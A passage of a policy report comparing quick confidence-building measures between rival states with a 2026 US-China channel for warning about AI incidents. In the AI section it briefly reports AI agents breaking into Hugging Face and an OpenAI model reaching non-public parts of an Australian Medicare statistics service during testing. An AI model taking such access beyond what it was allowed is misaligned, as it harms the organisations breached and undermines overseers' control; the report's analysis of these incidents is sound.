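| INCSEA | Collisions at sea | Mar 1968; 1971–72; May 1972; May 1972 | Less freedom to harass | None, since it left out submarines | Each navy saw the encounters | Fewer incidents reported; deliberate close passes since 2014 |
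| Stockholm agreement | Old fear of surprise attack | Jan 1984; summer 1986; Sep 1986; Jan 1987 | Exercises planned far ahead | Exercise plans, some army sites | On-site inspection | Rules renewed at Vienna; Russia stopped hosting inspections in 2022 |
| Seismic stations in Kazakhstan | Soviet pause in testing | 22 May, 28 May, 28 May and 9 Jul 1986 | About $1 million to start | None, since they shut down for Soviet tests | They were a trial of verification | Showed that monitoring near a test site was practical |
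| Risk reduction centres | No single event | 1983 (senators' plan); Nov 1985; Sep 1987; Apr 1988 | Two staffed watch rooms | Only what the notices contain | None | Thousands of messages a year |
| Missile launch notices | Moscow summit | 1982, then separately May 1988; May 1988; May 1988; 1988 | Almost nothing | Test dates and broad areas | The rival's own satellites | Outlasted the larger treaties |
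| Cuts in short-range nuclear weapons | Failed coup in Moscow | Sep 1991; Oct 1991; never signed; over a decade of withdrawals | Weapons both sides wanted to scrap | None | Inspections, never agreed | At least 25,000 weapons gone; the remainder unknown |
| Indian-Pakistani nuclear lists | Fear of a raid on Kahuta | Dec 1985; Dec 1985; Dec 1988; Jan 1992 | One list a year | Locations of declared sites | None agreed | Exchanged every year; effect in 2025 unclear |
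| Year 2000 warning centre | A fixed date | By Feb 1999; Feb 1999; Sep 1999; Dec 1999 | Some weeks of officers' time | Some American warning data | None | Opened on time; no alarm tested it |
| Syria flight-safety rules | Russian air strikes | All between 30 Sep and 20 Oct 2015 | Radio discipline, a telephone line | None | Crews saw close passes | Still in use three years later |
| Permanent warning centre, Moscow | Fear of false alarms | Sep 1998; Sep 1998; Jun 2000; never | A building, taxes, liability | Launch data from both sides | None | Never opened |
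| US-China maritime talks | Taiwan crisis of 1996 | Dec 1996; unclear; Jan 1998; Jan 1998 | A yearly meeting | None | None | Played no part in the 2001 collision |
| US-China defence telephone | No single event | Early 2000s; by Feb 2008; Feb 2008; by 2009 | A line and its staff | None | None | Helped in 2020; China refused a call in 2023 |
| US-China promise on commercial hacking | Threat of sanctions | All in Sep 2015 | Giving up some theft | None | Proof of where stolen files went | Hacking fell, then revived |
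| Korean military agreement | Summits of 2018 | All between Apr and late 2018 | Reconnaissance flights, mostly the South's | Emptied guard posts | Visits by the other army | Both sides dropped it |
| US-Russia line on Ukraine | Russian invasion | All by early Mar 2022 | One line | None | None | One use by late November 2022 |

Nearly every measure in the table had a low cost and gave away few secrets. Stockholm opened the most to inspectors, and it also needed the longest talks of any successful full-scale government agreement except INCSEA, which involved a long wait for Moscow.

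### A hotline and an arms cap

A hotline needs little trust. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that each government gains 9 if both build their ends, a government that builds alone loses 1, and both get 0 if neither builds. A government that expects its rival to build does best by building too. It can't gain by cheating, since a line that works at only one end is useless to both sides.

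The government still needs some reason to think its rival will go ahead. If the chance of that is p, building is worth 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above 0.1. So a government should build even if it thinks its rival will probably back out, as long as it puts the chance of that below 90%.

These numbers cover only the decision to build a hotline. Answering a call is a separate decision, and a government may well gain by refusing, as China's defence minister seems to have judged after the Americans shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023.

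An arms cap is different. Suppose two governments promise to hold a weapon to an agreed number, and each gets a payoff of 9 per round, say every three months, while both keep the promise. If one secretly builds more, it gets 12 and its honest rival gets −5. If both cheat, the cap collapses and both get 0. In a single round, cheating gives a government a higher payoff whatever its rival does, 12 instead of 9 if the rival is honest and 0 instead of −5 if the rival cheats. More trust doesn't solve this, since even a government certain of its rival's honesty would get 3 more by cheating.

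Restraint can still pay if the rounds repeat and cheating ends the deal. Let d be the weight that a government gives the next round compared with this one, so that with d at 0.9, a gain next round counts for nine-tenths of the same gain now. Suppose that the victim notices the cheating after k rounds and the cap then collapses for good. A government that keeps its promise gets 9 every round, which is worth

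9 + 9d + 9d² + … = 9 / (1 − d).

A cheat gets 12 for k rounds and nothing afterwards, which is worth

12 + 12d + … + 12dᵏ⁻¹ = 12(1 − dᵏ) / (1 − d).

Keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating when 9 ≥ 12(1 − dᵏ), or

dᵏ ≥ (12 − 9) / (12 − 0) = 0.25.

If the victim notices cheating after one round, d has to be at least 0.25, which nearly any government would manage. If it takes four rounds, d has to be at least about 0.71, and if it takes ten, about 0.87. The weight a government gives today to the moment when its rival would catch it is dᵏ, so that moment must count for at least a quarter as much as the present. A leader who expects to lose office soon, or who thinks the contest will be over by then, may not give it that much weight.

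The −5 drops out of the threshold because it doesn't affect the temptation to cheat. It does affect whether a government dares to sign, since it is what the honest side loses in each round before it notices the cheating. The threshold depends heavily on the prize for cheating. If the secret weapon were worth 30 instead of 12, the threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.7, and a cap under which four rounds of cheating went undetected would need a d of about 0.91.

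For most of the measures in the table that restrain behaviour, k was very short. A destroyer's crew sees at once that an aircraft has come too close, and satellites detect an unannounced missile within minutes. For the hacking promise, k could be much longer, because investigators could find a break-in and still not learn for years, if ever, whether a Chinese company had received the files.

The derivation also assumes that the victim responds as soon as it detects a violation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, doubts that Washington does. It says American officials are reluctant to confront violators because they want to protect the negotiating process, and that they keep observing an agreement long after the other side has stopped. If that is right, k should measure the delay before the victim responds, and faster detection alone won't shorten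 it.

### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Inspections would shorten the delay, but governments seldom accept them. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the fear of cheating can't be the whole reason. A state could dispel that fear by opening its bases, and with good enough monitoring its rival would not need to trust it or even care whether it had aggressive aims. But inspectors who come to count missiles also see the guards, the roads and the state of the army. Because of this transparency-security trade-off, monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the watching state would rather use what it has learned than keep to the deal.

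Again with invented numbers, suppose a state arming in secret has a one-in-ten chance of success in each round. Success is worth 80 to the state, and each attempt costs 1. The deal is worth 20 to it, which it loses if its rival catches it or if the new weapon works and becomes known. With d at 0.9, the expected gain from a round of cheating is 0.9 × 0.1 × 80 − 1, or 6.2. The expected loss is 0.9 × 20 × (0.1 + 0.9t), where t is the chance that the rival notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. To deter cheating, t must be at least about 0.27. If the chance of success doubles, t must be at least about 0.68.

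Now suppose that any monitoring able to catch more than half of such attempts would also show the watching state where to strike, and tempt it to do so. A deal with the slower state is still possible, with t between 0.27 and 0.5. For the faster state, no level of inspection would be both safe and enough to deter it.

Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three sets of negotiations. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that both hid weapons work and protected him. He had reason to fear the inspectors, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting plots against him. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count.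 They could not agree on armies or aircraft, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would reveal its weakness, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how rivals can check compliance without opening everything to inspection. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them itself. Negotiators settled on inspectors at one missile factory and a sensor that would identify a banned missile leaving the gate without revealing the details of other missiles. The two sides were still debating such arrangements in the last stages of the talks, after they had agreed on the limits.

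Most quick CBMs avoided this trade-off because negotiators picked measures that needed no access or left out whatever did. INCSEA left out submarines, and the seismic stations in Kazakhstan shut down when the Soviet Union tested a weapon. Abbott (1993) predicts this in *Trust but Verify*, arguing that states tend to design the information they exchange to suit the strategic problem they face. The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives are a harder case because counting short-range warheads would have meant letting inspectors into depots on naval bases. The two governments did not address that problem for decades.

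But the trade-off can't explain the most common failure in the table, unanswered calls, because a defence minister reveals no military secrets by answering the phone. Beijing and Pyongyang refused calls for political reasons, so better-designed monitoring would not have helped.

### Restraint without a treaty

The idea that enemies can cooperate without trusting each other is older than the hotline. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 essay, Schelling (2005) wrote that the American and Soviet interest in avoiding an accidental war "does not depend on trust and good faith". He thought the two sides might even need to admit their distrust before they could understand each other, because pretending to trust a rival makes common interests harder to see. He noted that ancient despots who hated each other still exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass.

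Schelling's main example was nuclear testing. By 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped testing for some time without a signed agreement or any right of inspection. Each presumably expected the other to resume if it did, and Schelling saw no reason why such an arrangement should not last. In 1961 he and the political scientist Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, which counted both treaties and informal, reciprocated restraint as arms control.

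The nuclear testing moratorium ended in September 1961, when Moscow resumed testing. Rivals can start informal restraint quickly and end it just as quickly, though the Korean military agreement also collapsed despite being signed.

Schelling also saw that informal restraint needs simpler rules than a treaty, because neither side has a text to consult. Two governments can both recognise a halt to all tests, but they are unlikely to arrive separately at the same list of permitted yields and altitudes. The 1991 exchange of pledges supports his point. The clearest promises, to scrap whole classes of weapon, went fairly well, while Americans and Russians turned out to mean different things by "central storage".

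He wanted governments to prepare for emergencies too, by settling in advance who would contact whom, what each side could ask for as reassurance, and which people and equipment would be ready to travel. He feared that a crisis would leave no time to find and train the people. Similar preparation let the American risk reduction centre reassure Moscow at once on 11 September 2001.

### Can small steps build trust?

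Schelling's argument works even if rivals never think better of each other. The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) considers how their opinions might improve, and argues that a state can reassure its rival by taking a risk that a hostile state would be less willing to take.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain his model with simple payoffs. Two states each choose to cooperate or compete. A state that only wants security gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it exploits its rival, 0 if both compete, and −1 if its rival exploits it. A hostile state gets 2 from exploiting its rival and only 1 from mutual cooperation. Neither state knows which kind it is facing.

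If two rivals meet only once, a security seeker should cooperate only when it thinks there is at least an even chance that the other is a security seeker too. A smaller round beforehand makes cooperation worthwhile at much lower odds. If each side puts the chance at 20 percent, then with these payoffs the first round works as a test when it carries between 40 percent and two-thirds of the stakes of the main one. A hostile state would also cooperate if the stakes were smaller, to set up a larger betrayal later, and a security seeker wouldn't take the risk if they were larger. Between those limits only security seekers cooperate, so each side learns whether the other is one. If each side puts the chance at 10 percent, the range narrows to between 20 and 25 percent.

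Kydd concludes that a suitable first step always exists, however suspicious the two sides are. When Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory, moderate stakes worked best, as the model predicted. But the players cooperated less often than the model implied, remained unsure even after good signals, and were still badly hampered by low initial trust. Foreign ministers may behave differently from laboratory players, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to be less suspicious.

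By this reasoning, most quick CBMs demand too little of a rival to show anything about its intentions. Even a government planning a surprise attack would want a hotline, if only to avoid an accidental war before it was ready. Soviet acceptance of on-site inspection in 1986 was more informative, because a state hiding an invasion force would have risked exposure. Kydd applies his theory to Gorbachev's efforts at reassurance. Distrustful governments can sign most quick CBMs because they risk little by doing so, but for the same reason these measures don't build much trust.

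The European record mostly supports the view that deep trust was not needed. *The challenges and contradictions in European confidence- and security-building* (2024) finds little indication that the Cold War measures made participants confident of each other's good intentions, and notes that exercises remained a point of conflict between NATO and Moscow. Trust may grow at lower levels. Schaller (2020) found that the military units responsible for arms control kept up fairly constructive working relations while relations between Russia and the West worsened. Those working relations did not keep the inspections going in 2022. The few days of trust that Simon and Simon see on the hotline would not require the leaders to change their general opinion of each other.

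### Which explanations survive the failures?

People who study successful confidence-building measures usually credit a few features for how quickly they were set up, but most of those features also appear in measures that failed.

Recent scares sped up several agreements, notably the hotline after Cuba and the flight rules over Syria. The 1988 agreement on launch notices came without one. The 2001 collision near Hainan was also a serious scare, but the United States and China agreed on no rules for such encounters until 2014. Whether a scare leads to quick agreement may depend on whether the two sides agree about what went wrong. After Cuba both leaders could blame slow messages, whereas Beijing blamed the American flights for the Hainan collision.

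Existing drafts saved time on the hotline and the launch notices, and the risk reduction centres borrowed their equipment and procedures from the hotline. American officials also had a tested model in INCSEA when they gave China a draft in 1996, but the resulting agreement set no rules for ships or aircraft. A draft can save negotiators months of work on wording, provided that both governments want its main provision.

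A summit can get an agreement signed, but the pressure to carry it out eases once the leaders go home. Presidents and their ministers signed INCSEA and the agreement on launch notices at summits, but they also signed the agreement for the permanent warning centre and announced the hacking promise at them. The Korean defence ministers signed their agreement at a summit too. The temporary centre in Colorado had a deadline for operating, not just for signing. It had to be working by New Year's Eve, and it was.

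Specialists negotiated many of the quick agreements. Naval officers wrote INCSEA, and communications experts settled the hotline's details. Fisher (1998), in *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building*, adds that the European talks drew less public attention than the nuclear ones, which possibly gave negotiators more room to compromise. Yet defence officials also produced the US-China maritime agreement, and in 1991 a few political appointees and ministry staff moved faster than any delegation had. Specialists probably help most when they will run the measure themselves and suffer if it fails. The Soviet admirals had both reasons to protect INCSEA, and they also enjoyed dealing directly with the US Navy.

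Equal duties on paper are common in both halves of the table. What seems to matter is whether the duties are worth roughly the same to each side. The Korean flight ban applied to both air forces, but the South depended much more on reconnaissance aircraft. Rules for safe encounters near the Chinese coast would bind both militaries and mainly protect Americans. Unequal duties can also work. In 1999 the Americans supplied the building, the equipment and the data in Colorado, and the Russians only had to come. (There is some risk of hindsight here, since it is easy to decide that a bargain was lopsided after one side has walked out.)

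Avoiding ratification saved time. The hotline memorandum and INCSEA took effect on the day of signature, while the Indian-Pakistani promise took two years to come into force and the 1974 treaty on nuclear tests took sixteen. The failed measures also skipped ratification, so avoiding it doesn't indicate whether a measure will last. Avoiding it may even make leaving easier, though Russia also suspended New START, which both countries had ratified.

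Separating a measure from larger disputes has the strongest record of producing quick agreement. The hotline was part of two disarmament plans, and the launch notices were part of START, until they were separated. Schelling points out, however, that a single measure may favour one side so much that the other refuses it, while in a large package each side's advantages tend to cancel out. Fisher likewise attributes the European measures partly to a wider bargain over trade and politics, in which governments could exchange concessions. Separation also works only while both governments respect it, and Beijing cancels military talks with Washington over Taiwan even though Washington regards the two as separate.

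A measure is more likely to last if each government would still want it to work when it was angriest with its rival. This test separates the lasting measures from the others better than any of these features does. India kept exchanging nuclear lists after the fighting of May 2025 because the lists protect its own reactors. Moscow had good reason to go on announcing missile tests, since an American misreading of a test would endanger Russia first. China, by contrast, lost nothing by leaving Lloyd Austin's call unanswered. Governments can apply this test before they sign, although their answers may change.

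### The case against quick measures

Marie-France Desjardins argues in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* that enthusiasts have oversold these measures. In her view, they take as much effort and painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing a rivalry, carry the same risk of failure, and achieve far less. Fisher reports that Desjardins, writing in the 1990s, complained that specialists were relabelling all sorts of contacts between states as confidence-building.

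The table mostly contradicts her on effort. The rules over Syria took 20 days and the hotline took 261, far less than the two decades of talks and delays that some arms treaties have needed. Stockholm fits her description much better. She has a stronger case on results, since hardly any of these measures reduced weapons, and the exception in the table, the 1991 pledges, isn't really a CBM.

A related objection is that rivals agree quickly only on what doesn't matter to them. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* that arms control must fail. The National Institute for Public Policy follows him in thinking it naive to expect hostile states to limit the forces they consider critical to their goals. The omissions in the table support this. The United States kept its submarines out of INCSEA, and India and Pakistan kept their cruise missiles out of the 2005 notices.

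A measure against accidents doesn't have to affect either side's critical forces. Even a government that intends to keep all its missiles loses if a false alarm leads it to launch them. The expected benefit of a measure is the chance that it prevents a disaster multiplied by the size of the disaster. When both sides have nuclear weapons, that benefit can be large even if the chance is tiny. Nobody has a good estimate of the chance, so this argument shows that measures requiring little of either side are worth having, but not that any particular one has prevented a war.

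Measures that demand little of rivals can also do harm by taking the place of something better. Sceptics warn that governments may treat confidence-building as a precondition for real negotiations, and that measures aimed at perceptions do not address the causes of a conflict. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a fair example of a measure delaying something better, since at least one former Pentagon official welcomed work on measuring large explosions as a way to put off a complete ban. The hotline is a poor example because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban in August 1963, the same month the line opened.

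Perhaps the most serious objection is that the measures follow a thaw and are then credited with causing it. Fisher considers the question open because nobody has clearly established whether CBMs changed perceptions in Europe, helped along a change that was already under way, or made no difference. Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, is more confident and calls their role in improving East-West relations essential, though secondary to formal arms control. INCSEA came at the height of détente and the launch notices came under Gorbachev, so the sceptics may well be right that the thaw led to these two measures rather than the reverse.

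Rivals do not need a thaw before they can agree. American and Russian officers wrote the Syrian rules a year and a half after Russia annexed Crimea, and the line on Ukraine opened within about a week of the invasion. Governments have also agreed on arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), according to New Books Network's summary, that upheaval at home, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make agreements between adversaries possible. A new leader might then bring about both the thaw and the measure, with neither causing the other. Gorbachev fits that account, and so does South Korea's Moon Jae-in, whose defence minister signed the military agreement in Moon's second year in office.

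All these arguments also rest only on measures that governments signed. If half of the failed proposals had a scare, a draft and a summit behind them too, those features would do little to explain the successes.

The best partial answer comes from proposals that failed at first and later succeeded almost unchanged. A hotline between Washington and Moscow was on offer for months in 1962 without result, then was agreed quickly in 1963. Procedures for giving notice of launches sat in a draft treaty for years, then became an agreement within weeks in 1988. Both proposals succeeded after being separated from a larger package, but the separation may not explain their success, because the Cuban crisis came between the two hotline offers and relations had warmed considerably before the launch agreement. The two warning centres are a better test of whether warmer relations mattered. The temporary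 centre opened while Washington and Moscow were quarrelling over Chechnya, and the permanent one remained unopened even in the months after September 2001, when relations were unusually good.

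## What have the United States and China agreed on AI incidents?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel for warning each other about serious AI accidents, theft or misuse. They announced it five days after Washington made the proposal public, which is faster than Gorbachev's answer to Bush in 1991. At the time, they were in disputes over computer chips and the copying of American AI models. Each government's announcement included one sentence about the channel, and by mid-November neither had said who would answer it.

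### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in California six months earlier. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that American officials called the talks "candid and constructive" and Chinese officials called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Neither side announced a practical result, and no second round followed.

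In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The promise had no verification measures, and it probably required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to let software launch a nuclear weapon.

Official contact on AI then lapsed until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese spokesman said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to gov.cn. That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he doubted such talks would happen if China were ahead in AI. He spoke of writing "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and then spreading them to the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most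 Powerful Models*.

Bessent's involvement was a change. According to a commentary from Fudan University, diplomats and science officials had shaped the Geneva round, but the two trade delegations now handled AI because they met often and already had a working relationship. Quartz (2026) cites a July Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American side in talks planned for September.

Chinese specialists had already suggested a similar channel. By June, the newsletter AI Safety in China was summarising proposals from Tsinghua University in Beijing, including one for "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents". Its proponent warned that one side might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack.

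### Five days in September

Relations were tense in the weeks before the talks. On 8 September, three American agencies formally accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the output of someone else's model. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. Beijing called the charge groundless (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

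Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a near miss from that spring, which CNN reported on 18 September. During the war with Iran, an analyst in US special operations used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was taking nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and said it did not hold up. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it did not know about the matter.

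This scare may have helped bring about the channel, but the talks had been in preparation since at least July, and Tsinghua scholars had suggested the idea before that. Huxiu suggests, based on the dates, that the scare produced the channel, but neither government has linked the two. The ship incident would also be an awkward first case for the channel, because Washington would have had to tell Beijing that it nearly boarded a Chinese vessel over a chatbot's mistake. Moscow had a similar reason to keep quiet about its false missile alarm in 1983.

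On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue had been established, and that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how the system would work. The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had one sentence on AI and did not mention a notification system.

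Beijing was still noncommittal four days later, when a *New York Times* reporter asked the foreign ministry to confirm Bessent's claim that the two sides had agreed on an emergency line. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, referred the reporter to China's earlier statement and to the department in charge, according to Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026). Trump received Xi at the White House that day.

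### Two versions of one paragraph

The White House published its announcement in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), at about 11:30 p.m. on Friday, 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) less than seven hours later. AI is the seventh item on the Chinese list.

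In both the American and Chinese versions of the text, the two countries agree to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American passage, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), matches the Chinese one almost word for word, so negotiators had probably settled the English text together.

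The most visible difference between the two statements is the name of the technology. The White House wrote "super intelligence", or SI, and said the two leaders had agreed to use the term. Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Chinese statement uses "AI" throughout. American officials now use SI for AI in general, so the two governments presumably mean the same thing. But most specialists use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, and a channel limited to those systems would exclude nearly every incident so far. The two governments would need to settle the terminology in any formal text.

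According to the American version, the dialogue was also already established and its next exchange would take place "by November 2026". According to the Chinese version, the two sides had agreed to establish it and would meet "in November".

In the Chinese statement, the two armed forces also promise to sign a memorandum "as soon as possible" on how they will prevent crises and communicate during them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes the Chinese document as light on details. The memorandum is not the legal basis for the AI channel, although a clash caused by a faulty AI system could involve both. It would add to the 2008 defence telephone link, which has been hampered more by refused calls than by a lack of written agreements.

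### Why both governments wanted it

Bessent explained the American motive most fully in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to open a direct line for prompt warnings about serious incidents, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

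Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A warning channel fits that view because it doesn't slow American companies down.

Washington also had to worry about accidents involving American AI. In July, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The same thing could plausibly happen to a Chinese company or ministry, and a Chinese official who saw 700 coordinated intruders arriving from American servers would have good reason to suspect the US government.

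China's public reasons are more general. According to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented the whole visit as progress towards a stable relationship based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, and said fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". That is hard to reconcile with American chip policy, so Wang was probably also criticising the policy.

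On 28 September a foreign reporter suggested to Guo that China, which had long argued for broad international rules on AI, had accepted the narrower American focus on safety and warnings. Guo avoided the comparison. According to the Russian agency Sputnik, he said China still wanted the United Nations to be the main forum and was also willing to talk to Washington. Xinhua reported that he also called such talks an important way to spread the benefits of AI. Beijing gives up nothing at the UN by talking to Washington directly, and the talks mark China as one of two leading AI powers, a status Chinese officials often mention.

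Each side has also told its own public that the other needed the talks more. Bessent did so in May. In July, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the race, especially after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries, according to Asia Times (2026). These claims contradict each other, but they made agreement easier because neither leader had to look like the one asking for help.

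### What they left out

Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that controls on exporting advanced chips to China were not on the agenda, according to Huxiu. The Fudan commentary had predicted that talks run by trade negotiators would drift towards export controls. Neither published list mentions distillation. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that later meetings might take up distillation and AI weapons, once the two sides trusted each other more.

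Negotiators kept the channel separate from these disputes, as with the hotline and the launch notices, and so far this has held. China sent its delegation to New York twelve days after the accusations of 8 September. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen three days later. By contrast, Beijing cancelled military talks in 2022 over a single visit to Taiwan.

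The AI channel is not fully separate from trade talks, however, because Bessent and He Lifeng run it and also negotiate tariffs. If the trade talks broke down, the two would no longer be meeting.

### Shenzhen, and a promise nobody wrote down

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that use AI. He called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

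No written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that the Chinese account referred to the two countries keeping AI "always under human control". The Chinese wording could be a looser version of what Bessent described, or a general principle that Beijing has endorsed for years.

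Bessent also gave two versions of the 2026 promise in the same interview. In one, humans take part in any military decision. In the other, no "major military operation" starts without a human. The second would allow a drone to choose its own targets once an operation had begun, and the first might not. Although the 2024 promise covered only nuclear weapons, both governments published it in clear wording. The 2026 promise covers far more, but its wording is too unsettled for another government to quote it to either side.

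Even a firm version would not have prevented the error over the cargo ship, because people were involved at every stage. An analyst asked the question, officers believed the answer and ordered the operation, and another person, who read the report sceptically, stopped it.

It is less clear whether the dialogue due in November took place. On 17 November, the day before the summit opened, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may treat the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. It is unknown whether specialists from the two sides, who would have to design the channel, also met.

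### What is public about the channel

| Question | What officials have said | What they have not said |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a warning? | Serious incidents involving a country's own models (Bessent) | What counts as serious, and who decides |
| Who sends and answers? | Bessent and He Lifeng led the September talks | Which offices, and whether anyone is on duty at night |
| How fast? | Promptly (Bessent) | A deadline for sending or acknowledging |
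| What happens next? | Nothing | What a warning contains, and whether the receiver may ask questions |
| Who understands the technology? | The two sides expect to share testing methods | Whether engineers or AI companies take part |

The description of which incidents would trigger a report has changed each time. On 20 September Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, the joint wording on 25 September referred only to incidents, and on 10 November Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving the sender's own models. The last version leaves out a lot. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, and if a criminal group in a third country used one to attack an American hospital, it isn't clear that Beijing would have anything to report.

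Huxiu thinks the main dispute will be over who decides that a threat is serious, since China insists on equal treatment and will not want Washington to set the threshold alone. The 1963 hotline needed no definition of a serious threat because leaders could send a message whenever they wanted. A duty to warn has to specify when it applies, and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents at least listed four cases.

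An accident in Australia shows how much is undecided. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and testing, one of its models got into non-public parts of a government service that reports Medicare statistics. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If the service had been Chinese, the incident would surely have qualified for a warning. But an American official can only pass on what a company has reported, so a line, however well staffed, would be useless if the company's report came three months late.

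### How quick was it?

Counting 20 September as the first of the four dates, the proposal, is a little generous, because Bessent announced it without details and it is hard to say whether China had anything concrete to accept. China accepted in principle sometime between that day, when Bessent implied it had, and 26 September, when Beijing confirmed it. There is no signed agreement, only the two announcements. Five days from proposal to agreement is therefore a fair count if "agreement" means agreeing to build something. Counting from the Beijing summit in May, the agreement took four months.

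Nobody has shown that the AI channel has opened. On 10 November 2026, 46 days after the White House announcement, Bessent still described it as something the two sides would establish. The Moscow-Washington hotline opened 71 days after its agreement was signed, and 5 December was 71 days after the AI channel was announced. The AI channel may have opened quietly since Bessent's speech, but neither government is known to have used it.

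The hotline's negotiators had settled the technical details before they signed. The American and Chinese leaders made their announcement first and left the technical details for later, as did the leaders who announced the permanent warning centre near Moscow.

### Supporters and doubters

Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua, said the channel could become the first mechanism between the two countries specifically for AI crises. He thinks it requires an admission that both sides are vulnerable, but not strategic trust. His colleague Xiao Qian made a similar argument before the summit in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), and found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the summit's working-level arrangements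 as an effort to make the relationship depend less on the two leaders getting along.

Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, agreed that the two governments could easily set up such a measure but questioned whether they would use it well. He also pointed out that it left out the companies, and he expected the race between them to continue. He is right about the race, but that is a weak objection to a channel meant to prevent misreadings.

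Christopher LaRoche made a more damaging criticism in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as reported by EconoTimes. He argued that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no common understanding of how to respond, so a technical failure could still look like an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could delay even that.

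Sun wants named contact points, a scale for classifying incidents and emergency procedures, which would supply most of what LaRoche says is missing. They differ mainly on how likely officials are to set these up. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted the morning after the announcement that nobody knew which incidents would qualify or what the notices would contain. Seven weeks later, the public record contained no more detail.

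Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could announce contact points and a threshold. They also have to finalise tariff cuts and decide what to do about the trade truce, which they extended by only two months in September.

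## Which features could carry over to frontier AI on short timelines?

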